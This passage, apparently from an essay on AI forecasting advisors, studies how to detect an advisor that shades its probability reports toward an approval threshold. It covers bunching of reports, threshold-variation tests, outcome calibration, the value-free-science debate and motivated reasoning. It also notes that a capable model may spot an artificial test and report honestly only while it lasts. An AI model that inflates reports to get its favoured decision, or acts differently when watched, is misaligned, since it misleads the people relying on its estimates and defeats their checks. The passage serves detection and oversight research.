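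In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. For three of the four models, the reported probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Telling a model about an accuracy score in the prompt is therefore not a substitute for training it on one.

### Reports that bunch at the threshold

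A company that suspects shading can first look at the distribution of reports, even before it knows how any proposals turned out. Suppose that reports come in whole percentages and that beliefs are evenly spread. An honest advisor will report exactly 80% for about one in every 100 proposals. An advisor that shades as in the running example will report 80% for about ten in every 100, and will almost never report anything from 71% to 79%. The difference will be obvious after a few hundred proposals.

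Rounding to the nearest tenth can also produce a cluster at 80%, but it produces an equal cluster at 70%, whereas the shading advisor leaves a gap below the threshold. The company can distinguish the two more clearly by moving the threshold to a less round number, such as 83%. Rounding would still produce a cluster at 80%, while shading would move the cluster to 83% if the advisor knew about the change and adapted to it.

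If programmers keep improving each change until the advisor's estimate reaches 0.8 and then submit it, most reports will be just above 0.8 and few will be just below, even if the advisor is honest. About 80% of the changes reported at 0.8 will then work, compared with only 75% in the shading case.

Shaded reports may also not cluster at the threshold. A gradual approval rule, a hidden threshold, or random variation in the model's output spreads the inflated reports out. An advisor that is not penalized for inaccuracy also has no reason to stop at the threshold, as in the variant of the selection experiment where the reports ended up near 1.

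### Reports that follow the threshold

The company can also run the earlier test by showing the advisor the same proposal in many separate conversations and varying the threshold. The table shows what four advisors would report about a change that has a 0.75 chance of working, given the evidence. The shading advisor has the stake from the running example. The anchored advisor has no stake, but its reports move a fifth of the way towards any threshold in the prompt.

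| Advisor | t = 0.60 | t = 0.80 | t = 0.84 | t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Overconfident | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shading | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Anchored | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The shading advisor raises its report as the threshold rises, but returns to its true belief when the threshold is too far away to reach. The anchored advisor's report keeps moving with the threshold, both up and down. An advisor that favours action gains nothing by lowering a report, so downward movement suggests anchoring or a preference for inaction.

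The threshold can also give an advisor an honest reason to change its estimate. If the company normally sets the threshold at 0.95 only for changes to its payment system, an advisor that sees 0.95 may reasonably infer that the change is riskier than it looks. The company can prevent this inference by drawing the thresholds at random and telling the advisor that it has done so.

The test needs repeated runs because reports vary even when nothing has changed. If reports on one proposal have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a shift of 0.05 with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a false negative takes about 90 runs at each threshold. The runs take computing time, but the company doesn't have to release anything or wait for outcomes.

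Finding no misreporting is less informative than finding it. The fixed habits mentioned earlier are one reason. Another is that a more capable model may recognise an artificial test, in which no approval is really at stake, and report honestly while the test lasts.

### Checking reports against outcomes

The company can use outcomes to check whether the reports are too high, whatever the reason. Suppose it collects K changes with a report of 0.8 and suspects that their real success rate is lower by Δ. It can set a cutoff halfway between the two rates and conclude that the reports are inflated if the observed rate falls below the cutoff. Lovén and colleagues show that the chance of error in either direction is then at most e^(−KΔ²/2). To keep this bound at or below 5%, K must be at least 2 ln(20)/Δ², or about 600 when Δ is 0.1.

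This bound holds for every possible success rate, so it requires more cases than most checks need. The table compares it with the usual normal approximation for reports of 0.8.

| True success rate | Overstatement | Outcomes by the bound | Outcomes by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 2,400 | 750 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 60,000 | 17,600 |

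Claims of certainty are easier to check because one failure disproves them. If changes to which the advisor assigns a success probability of 1 actually work 90% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 29 such changes will fail.

The number of proposals needed also depends on which reports the company checks. In the running example, a tenth of all proposals get an inflated report of 0.8, which overstates the probability by 0.05 on average. If the company checks only the reports of 0.8, collecting 750 outcomes takes about 7,500 proposals. If it checks all its releases together, the honest reports above 0.8 reduce the average overstatement to less than 0.02, and the company needs about 4,500 releases, or about 15,000 proposals.

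A success rate lower than the advisor's reported probabilities can have several innocent explanations. The advisor may be sincerely overconfident, or the software may have become harder to change since the advisor was trained. Even errors that are equally likely to be high or low can make the reports near a threshold too optimistic. Suppose 100 changes each have a 0.75 chance of working and 20 each have a 0.85 chance, and the advisor's estimates are 0.05 too high half the time and 0.05 too low the other half. About 60 changes will then get a report of 0.8. About 50 of these will come from the weaker group, so only about 77% of the 60 will work.

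An advisor that favours inaction is much harder to catch this way. The company blocks the changes whose chances the advisor understates, so it has no outcomes to compare with the reports. If the company released 1% of blocked changes at random, it would need more than 400,000 proposals to detect the understatement with the same 5% risk of error. The cluster of reports just below the threshold would be visible after a few hundred proposals.

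## Whether beliefs and values can be kept apart

Under a threshold rule, the advisor supplies the beliefs behind a decision and the principal supplies the values. The argument for this arrangement has four premises.

1. A good decision combines a probability with a valuation of the possible outcomes.
2. The advisor can form the probability without using the valuation.
3. The advisor reports the probability it has formed.
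4. The report does not depend on where the threshold lies.

If all four hold, the principal controls the values behind every decision by choosing t. The software company can become more cautious by raising its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and the advisor's reports stay the same.

### Whether one probability is enough

Few people deny that both probabilities and values matter to a decision, but a single probability of success may leave out too much about how bad a failure could be. Suppose two code changes each have a 0.9 chance of working. If the first fails, the company loses the usual 4, so releasing it earns 0.5 on average. The second has a 0.09 chance of an ordinary failure and a 0.01 chance of corrupting customer data, which would cost 100. Releasing it loses 0.46 on average, yet both changes pass a threshold of 0.8. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, gives the simpler example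 of a faulty belt buckle, which is embarrassing in a classroom but could be fatal on a mountain.

The company can ask for the probability of each kind of failure and assign its own cost to each. This keeps the division of labour, although the company now compares expected values instead of checking one number against t. But someone still has to list the kinds of failure, and if only the advisor knows that a change could corrupt data, the company depends on the advisor to mention it.

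Some statisticians have also proposed rules that don't require probabilities for the competing hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the largest expected loss. If the company had no test results and followed this rule, it would block every change, since the loss is 4 for a bad release and only 1 for a missed opportunity. Jeffrey objects that the rule treats nature as an opponent that chooses the worst probabilities for the decision-maker. He grants that such caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when.

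### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science have long asked whether anyone can form a probability without making value judgements. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

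In the terms used here, Rudner's scientist applies a threshold. The threshold should be 0.999 if wrongly passing a drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, and 0.9 if the ratio for belt buckles is nine to one. Rudner's argument is compatible with the division of labour, because the principal makes the judgement he describes by setting the threshold.

Jeffrey concluded that scientists should leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The same evidence might justify giving it to the monkeys but not to the children, so the scientist can't serve both by accepting or rejecting the batch. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would make the vet throw away usable vaccine. If the scientist tells both the probability that the batch is free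 of live virus, each can decide according to what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept a further hypothesis, that its probability is p. Accepting that would require its own judgement about how serious an error would be. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's business to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal" to it.

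Rudner's objection is weaker if the probability is the advisor's own degree of belief. Suppose the advisor can't tell whether a change belongs to a group that works 60% of the time or one that works 90%, and thinks the two equally likely. It can believe the change will work with probability 0.75 without accepting either figure. A release loses 0.25 on average whether the company uses 0.75 or averages the results for 0.6 and 0.9, so uncertainty about the probability requires no extra value judgement in this decision.

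Values do affect how long the advisor should keep investigating. A test that showed which group the change belonged to would be worth 0.25 to the company, which could then release the change if its chance was 0.9 and block it otherwise. It would be worth nothing to the hobbyist with a break-even point of 0.5, who would go ahead either way. An advisor that stops at 0.75 has in effect judged that the test isn't worth running. The principal can make this judgement instead by setting a testing budget or by asking how far additional evidence might move the estimate.

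### Later arguments on both sides

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of the argument generalises Rudner's assumption about how scientists must communicate their results. The form of a report can matter even when the belief is precise. If the advisor must report in tenths, it rounds a belief of 0.76 up to 0.8, and the company releases a change that loses 0.2 on average. Always rounding down would prevent this, but a company that breaks even at 0.75 would then miss good changes. A finer scale solves the problem for software, but public bodies often must use a few broad categories.

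Steele completes Rudner's argument about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. Even if an advisor doesn't choose what it believes, it chooses what to tell a principal, and that choice has consequences. This is a strong reason to doubt that reports will be honest, but it doesn't show that the belief itself contains a value judgement.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) takes the opposite side, arguing that scientists can avoid risky judgements by weakening their claims until the evidence puts them beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, say only that something is possible, or state what follows from an assumption. Betz takes as a model the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recommends a full probability distribution only where the evidence supports one. Where it doesn't, authors may give a range,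 an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change, or say that the process is poorly understood.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objects that scientists must still make a moral judgement about whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that a sufficiently cautious statement can be as secure as the fact that coal burns, which policy makers rely on without question. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* counters that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, and that the original criticism still applies to its work.

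This kind of caution makes a threshold rule harder to apply. If the advisor reports a chance "between 0.7 and 0.9", the company must decide whether to compare t with the bottom, middle or top of the range. That is a judgement about risk, and Betz would want the principal to make it. But if the advisor widens every range until it is almost certain to be right, most ranges will include the threshold of 0.8, and the rule will settle few decisions. An advisor with a stake in the decision can also misreport the width. If the company uses the bottom of the range, an advisor that favours action gains by reporting 0.80 to 0.85 when its evidence supports only 0.75 to 0.85.

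Winsberg accepts that beliefs and values differ but argues that people can hardly ever separate them in practice. If someone asks an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives, the expert's yes or no combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how bad it would be to be hit. The expert may not know how much each contributed to the answer. Scientific models contain many choices that mix the two in this way, and Winsberg doubts that scientists could list the values behind those choices, or that the public could give scientists a list of values to use.

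Scoring an advisor's estimates for accuracy partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't require examining the reasoning behind them. If the advisor's values have pushed its estimates up, the changes it rates at 0.8 will work less than 80% of the time, whether or not anyone can identify which choices raised the estimates. This check needs many comparable outcomes, so it is of little use for rare disasters. The choice of score is also not entirely neutral, since in the comparison of five strictly proper scores described earlier, the score used in training affected how well calibrated the forecasters became.

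### When the advisor has something riding on the event

Even an advisor that has formed its probability without regard to values may report something else. The earlier sections dealt with a stake in the decision. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, study a stake in the event itself, such as an engineer's shares in a company whose product may fail. They compare three ways of drawing out a probability:

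- **Lotteries.** The expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize at known odds. The odds at which she is indifferent give her probability.
- **Scoring rules.** The expert states a probability and receives a payment that depends on its accuracy.
- **Promissory notes.** The expert names a price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three methods reveal her belief. If the value of an extra dollar varies, the lottery still works as long as she has no other stake in the event, but the other two are reliable only when the payments are very small. If the value varies and she does have another stake, all three can give a number that differs from her belief.

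Suppose an engineer thinks a change has a 0.8 chance of working. She will have $200,000 if it works and $100,000 if it fails, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if it fails. In any small bet on the change, she weights success by 0.8 × 1 and failure by 0.2 × 2, a ratio of two to one, so all three methods give a probability of about 0.67. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore block a change that she thinks just meets it, even though she isn't trying to influence the company.

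An advisor that maximises its average reward doesn't have this problem, because its report can't change what it gains from the event. If the advisor has a stake in the decision, however, its report does affect whether it receives γ.

### Choices that fit two different beliefs

The engineer values money differently after a failure because she is poorer then. An advisor might also value a reward differently because of the event itself, even if the event doesn't change its wealth. Economists call this state-dependent utility. The table shows two advisors that place the same bets on a code change although their beliefs differ widely.

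| | First advisor | Second advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the change will work | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of one point if it works | 1 | 1 |
| Value of one point if it fails | 1 | 4 |
| Weight on success (belief × value) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight on failure (belief × value) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both advisors give success and failure equal weight, where weight is belief times value, so each accepts any bet that wins more points on success than it loses on failure. Under the Brier score, both report 0.5. Their choices show only the products of belief and value, and many combinations of beliefs and values give the same products.

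A developer could create the second advisor by accident. If failures are rare in the training data, the developer might count errors on failed changes four times as heavily. Training would then favour reporting a quarter of the odds the evidence supports. With a threshold of 0.8, the company would release only changes with at least a 0.94 chance of working. If beliefs are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the company would lose about 0.05 per proposal, half of what it would earn with honest reports.

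The test by Yamin and colleagues that compares stated probabilities with decisions would not detect this distortion. Different beliefs still lead to different reports, so once the researchers know the report, the decision adds no information about the outcome. The company could detect the distortion from outcomes, because 80% of the changes with a report of 0.5 would work. It could then correct every report by multiplying the reported odds by four, without knowing whether the advisor was pessimistic or had learned to care more about failures.

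Yamin and colleagues face a related ambiguity in their framework. Suppose a model blocks changes to payment code, which do fail more often. It may believe that these changes are riskier, or it may be averse to approving anything that involves payments. Its choices fit both explanations. Yamin and colleagues resolve this by convention, counting as belief any part of a model's decision-making that carries information about the outcome. Without some such restriction, a preference could explain any pattern of choices, and nothing about beliefs could be inferred from the data.

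Boutilier points out that, in general, a principal can't guarantee honest reports without full knowledge of the expert's utility function. To keep the advisor's values out of its reports, the principal may therefore first have to learn what those values are. The principal can avoid this by getting the report from a model with no stake in the decision, but then has to establish that the model has none.

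### Beliefs, reports and decisions

The last premise, that the report does not depend on the threshold, is false for any advisor that shades its reports. But a false report doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, so it helps to ask separately whether values stay out of the advisor's belief, whether they stay out of its report, and whether the decision follows the principal's values. The table shows the answers for a company with a break-even probability of 0.8.

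| Case | Belief fits the evidence | Report equals belief | Decisions follow the company's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, threshold 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stake of 0.01β, threshold 0.8 | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Stake of 0.01β, threshold 0.9 | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| No stake, threshold left at a supplier's default of 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Sincere belief 0.05 too high, threshold 0.8 | No | Yes | Not always |
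| Sincere belief 0.05 too high, threshold 0.85 | No | Yes | Yes |

When the threshold is raised to 0.9, some reports are false, but the company still makes the decisions it would want, as explained earlier. With the supplier's default threshold, every report is honest, but the company also releases changes with a 0.65 chance of working, because that threshold is based on someone else's view of the costs.

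The dependence on the threshold is hard to avoid. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the approval rule that serves the principal best also gives an advisor with a stake in the decision a reason to misreport. The false reports result from the advisor's stake combined with the principal's own attempt to apply its values.

The principal's control over decisions also comes in degrees. One way to measure it is to raise the threshold and see how much this changes the lowest belief that leads to a release. The table compares advisors that adapt fully to a rise in the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. The last three, like the well-meaning advisor described earlier, think the break-even probability should be 0.6. They differ in how much they care about the decision relative to accuracy, measured by k/β.

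| Advisor | Lowest belief released at t = 0.8 | Lowest belief released at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fixed stake, γ/β = 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Own break-even of 0.6, k/β = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Own break-even of 0.6, k/β = 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Own break-even of 0.6, no accuracy score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The fixed stake shifts every decision by the same amount, so the company keeps full control once it corrects for the shift. An advisor with its own view of the costs resists more as the threshold moves further from the one it would choose.

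### When the belief itself bends

An advisor may also favour a decision while reporting only what it believes. People often judge evidence less critically when they like the conclusion it supports, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If approval earns a reward in training, a model might similarly learn to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably and base its report on that interpretation.

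Suppose an advisor believes a change has a 0.7 probability of success, then sees four test results. Two are good and should each double the odds of success, and two are bad and should each halve them. The results cancel out, so the advisor's belief should stay at 0.7. If it dismisses one bad result as a fluke, its belief rises to 0.82. It honestly reports 0.82, and the company releases the change, which loses 0.5 on average.

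Moving the threshold exposes this only if the advisor's belief changes with the threshold. An advisor that always dismisses one bad result reports 0.82 at every threshold, just like an advisor that is overconfident for some other reason. But an advisor might dismiss results only when doing so would get the change approved. With a threshold of 0.6, it doesn't need to dismiss any and reports 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, it dismisses one bad result and reports 0.82, and with a threshold of 0.9, it dismisses both and reports 0.90. The threshold test detects this pattern but can't easily distinguish it from shading.

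The company might be able to distinguish the two advisors by asking, in the same conversation, the earlier follow-up question about whether a firm with a break-even probability of 0.75 should release the change. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.82 will say yes, while one that believes it is 0.7 but reported 0.8 should say no, unless it continues to misreport its belief. Asking in a new conversation that doesn't mention the threshold would not distinguish them, because both would return to 0.7. For the same reason, getting the estimate before the advisor learns the threshold guards against both distorted beliefs and false reports.

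To detect a belief that is distorted by the same amount at every threshold, the company has to vary the advisor's stake in the decision rather than the threshold. It could have the advisor assess similar changes from two projects, one where its training rewarded approval and one where it didn't. General overconfidence would inflate both sets of estimates equally, whereas a motivated belief would inflate mainly those for the rewarded project. The company would need to check the estimates against outcomes to rule out a real difference between the projects.

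An accuracy score penalizes a sincere error and a misreport equally, and approval earns the same reward in both cases, so training on these rewards could produce either fault. The two faults need different repairs. An advisor that is shading its reports still has the better estimate, and may reveal it as soon as the company removes the reward for approval. If the advisor has a motivated belief instead, the company must retrain it or give the evidence to another model, because the advisor has no better estimate to reveal.

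A model's internal activity might show whether it still holds the better estimate. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether a claim is true. But Yamin and colleagues warn that probes usually learn from examples that people have labelled, and the labels bring in outside information. If a probe returned 0.7 for a model that reported 0.82, the lower number might come partly from the labels rather than the model's beliefs.
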